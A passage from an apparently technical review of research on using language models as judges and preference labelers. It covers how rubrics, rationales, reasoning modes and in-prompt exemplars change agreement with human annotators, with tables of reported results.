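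In the original guidelines for judging a story's complexity, a score of 2 meant that the story was "somewhat simple with few elaborate elements". The new version added that these few elements were "underdeveloped, fragmented, or disconnected". Human annotators had given one disjointed story a 2. With the old guidelines, Claude gave it a 1 because it lacked structure, and DeepSeek gave it a 3 because its surreal passages seemed to add complexity. With the new guidelines, both models agreed with the annotators and gave it a 2.

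Zhang and colleagues tested the new guidelines on texts they had set aside, with four models: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Their main measure was Kendall's tau, which looks at every possible pair of texts and checks whether the model and the human annotators rank the two in the same order. Leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked in the same order} - \text{pairs ranked in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

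The average tau rose from 0.316 to 0.361 with guidelines based on DeepSeek's explanations, and to 0.341 with guidelines based on gpt-oss-120b's. The paper describes the larger gain as a 14.2% improvement, but ignoring ties, the share of pairs that the model and the annotators put in the same order rose only from about 66% to about 68%.

Two points is about the size of the gains in the PaLM 2 experiment. The comparison is rough because many of these pairs are unrelated texts, such as stories written for different prompts, whereas a preference labeler compares two responses to the same input.

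The gain is fairly consistent. With DeepSeek's explanations, tau rose on all eight qualities that Zhang and colleagues measured, though they tested only four models and only three of the increases were statistically significant. The new guidelines also made the four models agree more with each other on most qualities. The clearest exception was how engaging a story is, where the models had agreed very closely before. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the old guidelines had given the models a shared bias, but didn't test this.

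They also tried the new instructions and the new rubric separately on three of the qualities. The figures are values of tau.

| Quality judged | Original guidelines | New instructions only | New rubric only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement of short stories | 0.303 | 0.372 | 0.380 | 0.380 |
| Correctness of chatbot replies | 0.354 | 0.374 | 0.359 | 0.370 |
| Consistency of news summaries | 0.166 | 0.168 | 0.185 | 0.188 |

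On chatbot replies, most of the gain in agreement came from the new instructions, while on news summaries most of it came from the new rubric. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the original guidelines. The chatbot guidelines already described each score in detail but gave no procedure, while those for news summaries had no detailed rating scale. On stories, either change alone produced nearly all of the gain, and on chatbot replies both together did slightly worse than the instructions alone. So whether adding detail to a preamble helps depends more on what the preamble lacks than on how long it is.

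A higher tau doesn't prove that the new guidelines describe how the annotators thought. The method only requires an explanation to end in the right score, and a model can reach that score for the wrong reason. This may not matter for labelling, but it would if someone read the rewritten rubric as a finding about what people value in a story.

In the three datasets that recorded each annotator's score, Zhang and colleagues also made the task easier by discarding texts on which the annotators strongly disagreed. They drew the test texts at random from the same datasets, so the results show that a fitted preamble works on other texts from those datasets but don't show whether it works on texts from elsewhere.

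### When the material changes

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, tested whether a more detailed preamble raises agreement. They used GPT-5.4-nano and the open model Gemma 4 to score a stream of 500 turns from conversations between shoppers and a chatbot, in German and English. People had already rated the conversations from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization, and the researchers averaged the three ratings.

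The judges started with a prompt that a language model had written from a short description of the criteria. The software then revised the prompt up to six times, after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, using only earlier turns. So after turn 20, the researchers always tested the prompt on turns that had not been used to write it.

One of the methods rewrote only the rubric. At each revision, the larger GPT-5.4 read some recent turns with their human scores and wrote twelve new rubrics, six from scratch and six by editing the current one. The software tested these and the existing prompt on a small set of turns and kept the one whose scores were closest to the human scores. Other methods revised the instructions more freely or searched for good examples to include.

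In one set of streams, low-scoring turns came first and the mix changed abruptly after turn 214. Just before the change, GPT-5.4-nano's error was 58% lower with the medium-sized version of the rubric method than with the original, unfitted prompt. Just after the change, it was 12% higher. It was 11% lower after the next revision of the fitted prompt, and 25% lower by the end of the stream. These figures are medians over three streams. Gemma 4 showed a similar loss and recovery with the largest version of the method.

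The likely explanation is that the rubric had come to reflect the scores that were common in the first part of the stream, along with the standards behind them. Kleinkop and colleagues consider this plausible but note that their experiment doesn't establish it. The rubric method also had the sharpest falls. With GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, a combined method that revised the instructions and then selected examples still led the original prompt by 21% right after the change.

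The average error over the whole stream fell from 0.53 to 0.47 points when the software rewrote the rubric as soon as recent errors became too large, instead of on a fixed schedule. But this meant revising more often, and each revision costs money.

No method was best for both judges. The most accurate of the 23 versions and combinations for GPT-5.4-nano first revised the prompt's rules and examples, then its rubric, while Gemma 4 did about as well with the first step alone. Three runs per version are too few for a firm ranking, and Kleinkop and colleagues present this part as a first screening.

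A preference labeler might face a change like the one at turn 214 when it receives a new kind of input, or responses from a newly trained model that makes different mistakes from the old one. A preamble tuned on last month's pairs could then do worse than a plain one until someone collects fresh human labels and revises it. Kleinkop and colleagues gave their software a human score for every turn as soon as the judge had finished that turn. A developer who uses a labeler to avoid paying for human scores would have far fewer of them, and so would notice the drop in agreement later.

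## Does asking the labeler to reason first raise agreement?

When Lee and colleagues asked PaLM 2 for a rationale, agreement rose with every prompt on summaries but fell on harmlessness whenever the prompt contained examples. Later experiments suggest that small models gain more from a rationale than large ones, and that writing one makes a model's probabilities more extreme. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, also judge better when they reason. The improvement is mostly on pairs where one response contains a mistake the model can check.

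### The two-step procedure

Lee and colleagues got each label from PaLM 2 in two runs. For the first run, they changed the end of the preamble to request an explanation of which summary was better, instead of an output of 1 or 2. They also replaced the prompt's usual ending with a request to consider coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, followed by the word "Rationale:". PaLM 2 then generated at most 512 tokens.

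The second run, with the rationale in the prompt, produced the label. This run was needed because the log-probabilities of "1" and "2" indicate a preference only where the label is expected, and a free-form rationale may mention "Summary 1" and "Summary 2" several times without giving a verdict.

The rationales for summaries averaged 61 tokens, compared with 830 for the prompt. Lee and colleagues' cost estimate, which uses GPT-4's prices, attributes about 13% of the cost of a label to the rationale. But the estimate counts the prompt only once for each order of the summaries, and the model has to process the prompt again, along with the rationale, in a second run. This would nearly double the cost unless the software keeps the first reading of the prompt in memory.

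For the helpful dialogues, the request for a rationale went further, telling PaLM 2 to discuss the helpfulness and honesty of each response, explain which was better, and finally select one. If the model follows these instructions, its verdict is in the text before the second run starts, and the second run mostly copies it.

### Why a rationale can help or hurt

A language model spends a fixed amount of computation on each token. If it has to answer immediately, it must compare both summaries on every criterion in the computation for a single digit. If it first writes a sentence about accuracy and another about coverage, it can use those sentences when it picks the digit. For the beach post, it might write that Summary 1 leaves out that this is the man's first date.

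Mistakes in the model's reasoning can also affect its label, because the model generates the label after the reasoning. Lee and colleagues give an example in which someone worries that their girlfriend, who hasn't started college yet, will meet someone else there. One summary says, clumsily, that the writer feels insecure "due to lack of college graduation". PaLM 2 wrote that this summary was inaccurate because it said the girlfriend had graduated, but the summary doesn't say that. The mistake probably did no harm, since the model preferred the other summary, which was clearer anyway. It could have decided the label if the summaries had been closer in quality.

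That rationale also starts with the verdict, "Summary 2 is better", and then gives reasons. Another rationale in the paper, about a pair of adopted kittens, has the same structure. PaLM 2 writes from left to right, so in both cases it named a winner before discussing any of the criteria, and the reasons that followed could justify its choice but were unlikely to change it.

Given an exemplar, PaLM 2 scored each summary on all four axes before choosing one. On the college post, however, it criticised Summary 1 three times, under accuracy, coverage and overall quality, for not mentioning that the girlfriend hadn't begun college. The rationales were more orderly with the exemplar, but PaLM 2's choices didn't agree with the annotators' more often.

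### How a rationale sharpens the label

Before a model writes a rationale, its probabilities reflect several arguments, some for each response. After it writes out one argument, they mostly reflect that one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) calls this effect "sharpening".

In the invented beach post example, the soft label was 0.25 for Summary 1 and 0.75 for Summary 2. If the model first writes a rationale concluding that Summary 2 is better because it mentions the first date, the log-probability of "1" might then be −6.91 and that of "2" −0.001. The soft label would then be 0.001 for Summary 1 and 0.999 for Summary 2.

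Wang and colleagues measured the width of such distributions by their standard deviation. With two options, coded as 0 and 1, and a probability p for one of them, it is

$$s = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

It is 0.5 when the model is evenly split and 0 when it is certain. The next table shows what happens to the label for the beach post. Its last column shows how much higher a reward model learns to score Summary 2 than Summary 1 if it fits the label exactly.

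| Label for the beach post | Summary 1 | Summary 2 | Standard deviation | Lead in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rationale | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.433 | 1.10 |
| After the rationale | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.032 | 6.91 |
| After the rationale, limited to 40–60% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.490 | 0.41 |

The labeler chooses Summary 2 in all three rows, so agreement is the same, but the training signal is very different. After the rationale, the reward model is trained to score Summary 2 far higher, although the only new evidence is a paragraph the labeler wrote itself. If the labeler had happened to argue for Summary 1, the label might have been almost as extreme in the other direction.

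In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the effect was strong. When GPT-4o chose between two responses from RewardBench, the average standard deviation was 0.065 without a rationale and 0.002 with one. On MT-Bench it fell from 0.114 to 0.012. If a labeler were evenly split on some pairs and certain about the rest, an average of 0.065 would mean that it was split on about one pair in eight, and 0.002 would mean one pair in 250. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, was less certain than GPT-4o both with and without a rationale, though its average on RewardBench fell from 0.318 to 0.215.

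Part of the uncertainty lost through sharpening was useful. For MT-Bench, Wang and colleagues compared each soft label with the average of the human votes, so if two of three voters preferred a response, its ideal label was 0.67. Over 1,814 comparisons, the mean squared error of GPT-4o's soft labels was 0.101 without a rationale and 0.136 with one. Yet the rationale made GPT-4o slightly better at picking the winner, raising its accuracy from 85.9% to 87.3% on the 1,132 comparisons where all the voters agreed. With Llama, a rationale improved both figures.

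The effect also shows when the two responses swap places. On RewardBench, the swap changed GPT-4o's soft label by almost the same amount on average with a rationale (0.086) as without one (0.087), but the average squared change was 0.083 with a rationale and 0.037 without. Squaring reduces a shift of 0.3 to 0.09 but leaves a complete reversal at 1. So nearly all of the change with a rationale came from complete reversals, while much of the change without one came from moderate shifts.

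### How Constitutional AI limited the probabilities

Anthropic's researchers had met the same problem in their 2022 work on Constitutional AI. When they asked their labeler to reason step by step, it usually stated in its reasoning which response was better. The probabilities it then gave were close to 0% or 100% and didn't match how often it was right. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60% before using them for training. Without the limit, the assistant they trained learned to give more extreme responses.

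The last row of the table shows the beach post with this limit applied. The reward model learns a lead of 0.41 for Summary 2, less than half the lead it would have learned if the labeler had not written a rationale.

Limiting the labels to between 0.40 and 0.60 fixes the overconfidence crudely. After a rationale, almost every label falls outside that range and becomes 0.40 or 0.60, so an obvious case gets the same weight as a close one. The limit can't restore the information about which pairs were close, because the rationale has already removed it. A developer who wants that information has to read the probabilities before the model reasons, or sample several rationales and average the results.

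### Scoring and choosing gave opposite results

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a rationale makes the verdict more accurate. Besides GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, they used Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B, a model trained specifically as a judge. The prompt asked either for "a short explanation" before the verdict or for the verdict alone. The models either scored each response separately from 1 to 9, scored both in one prompt, or chose the better of the two. When both responses were in one prompt, the models judged them in both orders.

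Wang and colleagues compared taking the model's most likely score with averaging all nine scores, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that a model gives response A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and response B a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The responses tie if we take the most likely score, which is 7 for both, but A wins on the averages, 7.4 to 6.6. After writing a rationale, the model may be almost certain of a 7 for both responses, which makes the averages nearly equal too.

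With averaged scores, the models did better without a rationale in 30 of 40 cases. The cases cover every combination of four models, two scoring methods and five test sets (the four categories of RewardBench, plus MT-Bench). The small models gained most from dropping the rationale. When the models scored each response separately, dropping it raised Llama's accuracy on RewardBench from 72.7% to 79.3%, but GPT-4o's only from 87.4% to 88.0%.

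When the models scored responses separately, dropping the rationale raised accuracy on RewardBench across the four models by 6.5 points with averaged scores, but by only 1.4 points with the most likely score.

When the models had to choose directly, as a preference labeler does, the result was nearly the opposite. The table gives accuracy in per cent, using the averaged probabilities. The last column for each test set gives the accuracy when the model scored both responses in one prompt, with no rationale.

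| Labeler | RewardBench: choice after rationale | RewardBench: choice alone | RewardBench: two scores alone | MT-Bench: choice after rationale | MT-Bench: choice alone | MT-Bench: two scores alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 90.5 | 87.6 | 87.3 | 85.9 | 86.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2 | 68.6 | 76.8 | 80.0 | 76.5 | 81.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.9 | 59.1 | 71.0 | 73.5 | 65.5 | 80.4 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 69.7 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 75.4 | 33.4 | 80.9 |

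All three small models chose better when they wrote a rationale first. GPT-4o improved only on MT-Bench, by 1.4 points, and did 1.9 points worse on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that small models find it hard to compare two responses at once, so the benefit of reasoning outweighs the harm from sharpening their distribution over judgments, while a stronger model can make the comparison without writing out its reasoning.

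Prometheus's 33.4% on MT-Bench without an explanation shouldn't count as evidence that reasoning helps. It is far below the 50% that guessing would give, which suggests that the model mishandled the answer format. The gains of 3.5 to 8.0 points for Llama and Mistral are more believable estimates of what a rationale adds for a model of this size.

For small models, though, it may be best to ask for a score for each response, without a rationale. All three did better this way than when they reasoned and then chose. Wang and colleagues point out that scoring each response is itself a small reasoning step. It takes only a few tokens and preserves more of the model's uncertainty than a written rationale does.

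The result was similar when GPT-4o ranked all six responses to an MT-Bench question at once. Its ranking matched the human votes in 86.8% of comparisons when it wrote the ranking immediately, but in only 83.7% when the prompt had it list its verdict on every pair first.

Wang and colleagues tried only one request for reasoning in each setting and didn't tune it. A better request, such as one that forbids the model to name a winner before discussing both responses, might have helped more. The results show the effect of an ordinary request for a short explanation, so they don't set an upper limit on what a rationale can do.

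### Sampling several rationales

A single rationale may commit the model to one argument, so one remedy is to sample several rationales and average the resulting labels. Researchers first used this technique, called self-consistency, for problems with a definite answer, such as arithmetic.

Lee and colleagues tested the use of several rationales per pair on the Reddit summaries. Their ordinary rationales used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most likely next token, so the same prompt always gives the same text. To get different rationales, they raised the temperature, which makes less likely tokens more common. PaLM 2 agreed with the annotators on 78.0% of pairs with one greedy rationale. With 16 sampled rationales, agreement was 76.2% at a temperature of 0.3, 75.1% at 0.5, 74.0% at 0.7 and 72.8% at 1.0.

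So the labeler used up to 16 times as much computation and agreed with people less. Lee and colleagues suspect that a higher temperature leads to worse rationales. They found no common pattern in the rationales they read, but the example they print fits this explanation. In the post about the kittens, someone wants a refund because the animals had a parasite, giardia, which only Summary 1 mentions. At a temperature of 1.0, PaLM 2 wrongly attributed this detail to Summary 2 and preferred that summary. With greedy decoding, it had preferred Summary 1.

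The test changed the temperature and the number of rationales together. Lee and colleagues report no result for a single rationale at a temperature above 0, so their figures don't show whether averaging helped. It may well have helped. If one rationale at a temperature of 1.0 gave 70% agreement, for instance, then averaging 16 would have recovered almost three points. But averaging didn't make up for all the agreement lost at the higher temperature. Four samples were about as good as 16, since the results differed by at most 0.4 points.

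There is also reason to expect averaging over rationales to help less here than in arithmetic. Wrong solutions to an arithmetic problem tend to end in many different numbers, so the right answer can be the most common one even if most solutions are wrong. A preference label has only two possible values, so all the wrong rationales end in the same one. Averaging therefore reduces chance variation and strengthens whatever leaning the model already has. Suppose that 60% of a model's rationales for a pair favour the response that people prefer, and that each is an independent draw. The majority of 15 rationales will then be right about 79% of the time. If only 40% favour that response, the majority will be right about 21% of the time, which is worse than a single rationale.

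Agreement is also an incomplete test of self-consistency, because it rounds the averaged soft label to a choice of one summary. If ten of sixteen rationales favour Summary 2, the average would be roughly 0.62, even if each rationale alone gives 0.001 or 0.999. Averaging would therefore restore some of the spread that sharpening removes. Lee and colleagues didn't measure whether the averaged labels were better calibrated or trained a better reward model.

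### Models trained to reason

All the rationales so far came from models prompted to reason. A reasoning model is trained to produce a long trace before its answer, in which it may abandon a mistaken approach and start again. Developers don't need to ask for this trace, though they may be able to limit it or switch it off.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models from Alibaba, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on the four categories of RewardBench. These models have a "thinking" mode that a developer can switch on or off without changing the prompt, which allows a clean comparison of judging with and without reasoning. Each model judged every pair of responses in both orders.

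Jayarao and colleagues also tested the models with thinking switched off but with three, five or seven labelled examples, a good answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet for reference, or a rubric written for the particular part of RewardBench. They also tested combining several verdicts on the same pair. For each method, they estimated the computation relative to the plain prompt. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, with accuracy in per cent. The last two columns are simple averages over the four categories.

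| Method | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 exemplars | 92.0 | 65.5 | 90.6 | 80.7 | 82.2 | 3.7 |
| 7 exemplars | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| Reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
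| Several verdicts combined | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| Thinking switched on | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

Thinking raised average accuracy by 10.5 points and less than doubled the computation. The smaller models gained almost as much, rising from 51.9% to 62.0% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 67.6% to 77.9% for the 1.7-billion one. With thinking on, the 1.7-billion model was nearly as accurate as the 4-billion model with thinking off.

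Most of the gains came in two categories, "Reasoning" and "Chat Hard". "Reasoning" consists of mathematics and code, where a model that works through the problem can find the error in the worse response. "Chat Hard" contains pairs in which the worse response looks good at first. On ordinary chat, the 4-billion-parameter model was already right 95% of the time, and thinking added one percentage point.

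Thinking also introduced some errors. In Chat Hard, the 4-billion-parameter model got 22.5% of cases right only with thinking on, and 4.0% right only with thinking off. The gap was smaller in Safety, at 6.2% against 2.7%. Jayarao and colleagues suggest saving computation by using thinking only for difficult cases. A developer would first need a way to recognise those cases. The uncertainty in a label produced without reasoning is an obvious candidate, but the study didn't test it.

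On Safety, the rubric beat thinking by 7.6 points with the 4-billion-parameter model and by 12.8 points with the 1.7-billion-parameter one. Jayarao and colleagues explain that judging safety means applying a policy. Their rubrics describe what a correct refusal looks like, penalise responses that refuse but still pass on harmful material, and warn against refusing harmless requests. A model can't work out by reasoning alone which policy the people who labelled the pairs had in mind. The researchers also wrote a separate rubric for each part of the benchmark, an advantage that developers labelling new data rarely have, because they seldom know so precisely what a good response looks like.

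On Safety, even the exemplars and the reference answer worked better than thinking for the 4-billion-parameter model. The results don't include thinking combined with a rubric, which would be the most useful comparison for a developer who already has written criteria.

Some of Jayarao and colleagues' general claims don't hold for their smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. In Chat Hard, it did slightly better with exemplars than with thinking, although they write that thinking gave the highest accuracy at all three sizes. On Safety, it scored 44.0% with a rubric and 48.1% with thinking, although they write that rubrics did best at every size. Most of these scores are below 50%, so their ranking means little. They also draw a safer conclusion, that a model can be too small to judge difficult pairs whether it reasons or not.

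The row for several verdicts supplies part of the comparison missing from the self-consistency test. The single verdict and the combined ones both came from a model with thinking off, and the only reported difference is that the model judged each pair repeatedly to produce the combined ones. For the 4-billion-parameter model, tripling the computation added between 0.3 and 1.6 points, depending on the category. This suggests that averaging verdicts has little effect, but the same may not be true of rationales, which vary more than bare verdicts.

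### How far the result for reasoning models carries over

The two studies don't fairly compare prompted reasoning with trained reasoning, because they tested different models. On RewardBench's mathematics and code, GPT-4o scored 93.0% after a short explanation and 93.6% without one, while thinking raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score by 19 points. But GPT-4o is a much stronger model and had little room to improve. Llama 3.1 8B, which is closer in size to the Qwen3 models, gained 13.7 points in the same category from a short explanation. A fair test would run one model both ways, with a short explanation and thinking off, then with thinking on. Jayarao and colleagues list no such comparison.

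Thinking made the 4-billion-parameter judge harder to mislead. In one test, another model padded the worse response with extra text. The judge's verdicts were consistent in 73.9% of cases with thinking off and 83.5% with it on. Other tests added an irrelevant sentence about one of the assistants, or stated that 90% of people preferred one of them. On average, thinking made the verdicts more consistent in those tests too.

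The gain also appeared in other languages. On a sample of M-RewardBench, a translated version of the benchmark, thinking raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average over 23 languages from 75.6% to 84.5%. Mathematics and code again contributed most to the gain, rising from 73.3% to 93.6%, while ordinary chat didn't improve.

This pattern matters for preference labelling because in many pairs neither response has an error to find. Two summaries of the beach post can both be accurate and differ only in what they leave out. RewardBench contains few such pairs, so the 10-point gain is little evidence about them. MT-Bench is a closer test because its labels are people's votes, but Wang and colleagues used only unanimous votes to measure accuracy, and none of their models was a reasoning model. The 2026 study of ten reasoning models doesn't show whether reasoning helps on such pairs either, because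 it varied reasoning effort only on exam answers, where it made no difference.

Jayarao and colleagues also read the verdicts from the text and ignored the probabilities, so it is unclear whether a long trace pushes the soft label toward 0 or 1 as much as a short rationale does. A trace that ends in a firm conclusion would probably have the same effect.

### Reasoning and consistent criteria

A labeler can also reason well about each pair and still apply different standards from one pair to the next. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, looked for this problem without human labels. They collected 650 questions with six answers each and had models compare all 15 pairs of answers to each question, in both orders.

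The researchers counted two kinds of inconsistency. A verdict could change when the two answers swapped places, or a set of verdicts could fail to form a ranking, for example when a model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Even the best models in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, in which one model had written all six answers.

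More reasoning helped only slightly, but asking the model to write its own rubric reduced changed verdicts by 16.1% and the number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a valid ranking by 11.0%. Feng and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to "situational preference", meaning that a model without fixed criteria may reward brevity in one pair and completeness in the next.

A model can also reason before its verdict by writing its own rubric, where it lists what a good answer needs instead of arguing for one of the two responses. For the beach post, it might write that a summary must include the man's question and mention that this is his first date. It could then apply the same two requirements to every summary of the post.

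A labeler can be consistent, however, without agreeing with people. One that always preferred the longer response would be perfectly consistent and often wrong. Feng and colleagues found that across 13 models, the more consistent judges also tended to score higher on two benchmarks with known answers, with rank correlations of about 0.8 and 0.9. Consistency is therefore a useful sign when comparing models. But a prompt that makes one model more consistent may not bring its labels closer to people's, because the rubric the model writes may leave out what those people value.

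## Do examples in the prompt help or hurt?

Exemplars convey what annotators care about more directly than a rubric does, because each one contains a judgement that a person made or approved. But Lee and colleagues saw a gain only on harmlessness. In a later test on 29 other tasks, exemplars changed average agreement very little, although they caused large gains and losses on individual tasks.

### What an exemplar can convey

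An exemplar at least shows the model the output format. The bare version of Lee and colleagues' summary exemplar contains the post about the broken friendship, two summaries of it, and the line "Preferred Summary=1". That line shows that the answer should be a single digit, which is useful for small models that would otherwise write a sentence.

One version of the exemplar gives only the label, with no reason why Summary 1 is better. The other adds a score and a reason for every axis, paraphrased here.

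| | Summary 1 | Summary 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Asks whether to wish the former friend a happy birthday, and what readers think of "no contact" | Asks about the birthday too, adds that the writer broke "no contact" and is too needy |
| Coherence | 7: understandable, grammar could be better | 3: long-winded, several grammatical errors |
| Accuracy | 9: nothing misleading | 4: the writer did not break "no contact" |
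| Coverage | 6: leaves out the neediness | 8: has the key points |
| Overall quality | 7 | 4 |
| Label | Preferred | |

This version also gives a hint about how to weigh the axes, which the long preamble doesn't explain. Summary 2 loses despite its better coverage, which shows that clarity and accuracy together can outweigh coverage. A single exemplar doesn't show how the model should weigh a much smaller error.

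A larger set of examples can also show the model the annotators' standards, such as how much clumsy wording they tolerate or whether they like long replies. This should matter most for collections like Anthropic's dialogues, which have no official rubric to copy into the prompt. If all the examples come from one annotator, they may reflect that person's taste.

### How exemplars can mislead

A model may use the mix of labels in the exemplars as a cue to the answer. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested this by having Llama 3.1 8B judge, Yes or No, whether another model's answers to questions about videos matched the correct ones. They varied the number of Yes and No labels among the four exemplars in the judge's prompt.

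Two people labelled 200 answers from each of two datasets, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements. Under the resulting consensus, 56.5% of the answers from the first dataset were accepted. The table compares the judge's labels with the consensus, and its last column is calculated from the error counts.

| Labels in the exemplars | Answers the judge accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Agreement |
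|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Yes, 3 No | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 68.5% |
| 2 Yes, 2 No (first set) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 59.0% |
| 2 Yes, 2 No (second set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 65.5% |
| 3 Yes, 1 No | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 63.5% |

With three examples labelled Yes, the judge accepted more answers than the consensus did, by 29.5 percentage points on the first dataset and 19.5 on the second. Three examples labelled No didn't cause a comparable drop. Ahmad and colleagues suspect that the judge already leaned towards Yes and that the No labels only offset this, but they didn't record the probabilities that could confirm it. The size of the effect is also uncertain because they had only one set of examples with mostly Yes labels, and it contained a different mix of question types.

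The problem would not have been visible from the agreement figures alone, because the set with three Yes labels scored between the two balanced sets. A developer also has to check how often the judge gives each label.

Ahmad and colleagues didn't test judges that choose between two responses. For a preference labeler, the equivalent mistake is a prompt in which most exemplars have the label "1". If this biases the model towards "1" on every pair, running each pair in both orders should cancel most of the bias, because each response comes first once. Swapping the order can't correct a bias towards some other feature that the winning responses share. For example, if the longer response wins in every exemplar, the model may start to favour longer responses, whichever order they appear in.

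The order of the examples can matter too. Ahmad and colleagues cite a 2022 study of classification in which order alone changed accuracy by up to 30 points. One possible reason is recency bias, a tendency to favour the label that appears last in the prompt.

Models also copy surface features of an exemplar, such as its wording. The first score in the friendship exemplar is a 7 for coherence, with the comment that the summary is "generally understandable". When PaLM 2 judged the post about the girlfriend who hadn't started college, it also began with a 7 for coherence, and its comment started with the same five words. It probably copied the wording, though the matching score may be a coincidence. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar effect in assistants that store their users' preferences. Words from an irrelevant preference had almost no chance of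 appearing in an answer about a cat, but became significantly more likely once the preference was in the prompt.

Finally, examples make the prompt longer. For summaries, eight examples add about 2,400 words of unrelated text to the roughly 300 that the model has to judge.

### Were badly chosen exemplars to blame?

Adding one hand-picked example to the base prompt did not raise agreement with human judgements of summaries. To check whether they had chosen a poor example, Lee and colleagues ran the one-example prompt ten more times, each with a different, randomly chosen example. The best of these runs reached 76.1% agreement, the same as the prompt with no example.

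The best of ten runs is a generous measure, because luck alone will lift some runs above the average. Even the best run didn't beat the plain prompt, so choosing a single exemplar more carefully probably wouldn't have helped much. However, Lee and colleagues don't report the average or the worst run, so we can't tell how much harm a bad exemplar can do. They also ran this check only on summaries, with the short preamble and a bare label, so poorly chosen exemplars could still have contributed to the large drop with eight exemplars or the small losses on helpfulness.

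Their explanation is that PaLM 2 may already have understood both tasks well enough, making the exemplars "unhelpful or distracting". "Unhelpful" and "distracting" are different claims, and each could be tested.

If the model already understands the task, it shouldn't need the labels in the examples. A researcher could test this by reversing the labels and checking whether agreement with human judgements falls. If it doesn't, the model wasn't learning the criteria from the labels. That result wouldn't be too surprising, since Ahmad and colleagues cite another 2022 study in which the mix of labels affected a model's output more than whether the examples were correct.

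A stronger test would use a criterion that no model could guess, such as preferring the summary that mentions the writer's age. If examples helped with this rule but not with ordinary summaries, Lee and colleagues' explanation would be much more plausible. Jayarao and colleagues' finding that examples helped a small model also fits this explanation, because a small model has presumably learned less in training.

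To test for distraction, a researcher could replace the examples with unlabelled posts and summaries of the same length. If agreement fell by as much as it did with the examples, the extra text alone could explain the loss.

### Why harmlessness was the exception

The examples may simply have cleared up a confusing prompt. The task is to pick the *most harmful* response, but the prompt ends with "Preferred Response=", which a model could reasonably interpret as the safer one.

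PaLM 2 must have read the question correctly most of the time even without exemplars, or its agreement would have been far below 50%. But occasionally reading the question backwards would be enough to explain the gain from exemplars. Suppose the model agrees with the annotators on 72.1% of pairs when it reads the question correctly and on 27.9% when it reads it backwards. If it reads the question backwards for 6% of pairs, its overall agreement is about 69.4%, which is its score without exemplars.

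This explanation is easy to test by changing the ending to "More harmful response=" and leaving out the exemplars. If agreement rose to about 72%, the exemplars had only clarified the prompt. If it stayed near 69%, they had probably shown the model something about what the crowdworkers considered harmful. In the ransomware exemplar, for instance, the reply that explains how to take over a computer counts as more harmful than the one that describes what ransomware does.

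The results with reasoning don't clearly support either explanation. A model that writes about the harm in each reply should be less likely to read the question backwards, yet agreement reached only 70.6% when the prompt asked for reasoning and gave no examples. Adding examples to that prompt lowered agreement.

The two harmlessness exemplars were also better balanced than the single summary exemplar. One has the label 2 and its more harmful reply is the longer one, while the other has the label 1 and its more harmful reply is the shorter one. In the summary exemplar, the preferred summary is both the first and the shorter of the two, and there is no second exemplar to balance this.

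### Human-labelled exemplars on 29 tasks

*Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (van den Burg, Suzuki et al., 2025) found that adding a few examples to the prompt barely changed average agreement with people. The paper tested three models on 29 judging tasks, most of which were ratings. The prompt included one example for every possible label, chosen from cases where the human annotators had agreed. Average accuracy rose by 0.8 points for Claude 3 Sonnet and 1.1 for Mixtral 8x7B, and fell by 1.4 for Llama 3 70B.

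These small averages hide large changes on single tasks. Here are four of them, with accuracy in per cent before and after adding exemplars.

| Task | Claude 3 Sonnet | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency of news summaries | 4.5 → 35.6 | 3.3 → 8.9 | 2.6 → 4.6 |
| Consistency of news summaries | 83.6 → 75.0 | 68.8 → 12.0 | 68.8 → 36.6 |
| Coherence of reasoning (DROP) | 72.7 → 71.3 | 34.7 → 74.5 | 67.6 → 63.5 |
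| Choosing the better response (LLMBar) | 85.1 → 84.7 | 77.2 → 71.8 | 86.5 → 81.1 |

Claude improved on 15 tasks and got worse on 13. Its average gain came entirely from fluency; on the other 28 tasks, it lost 0.3 points on average.

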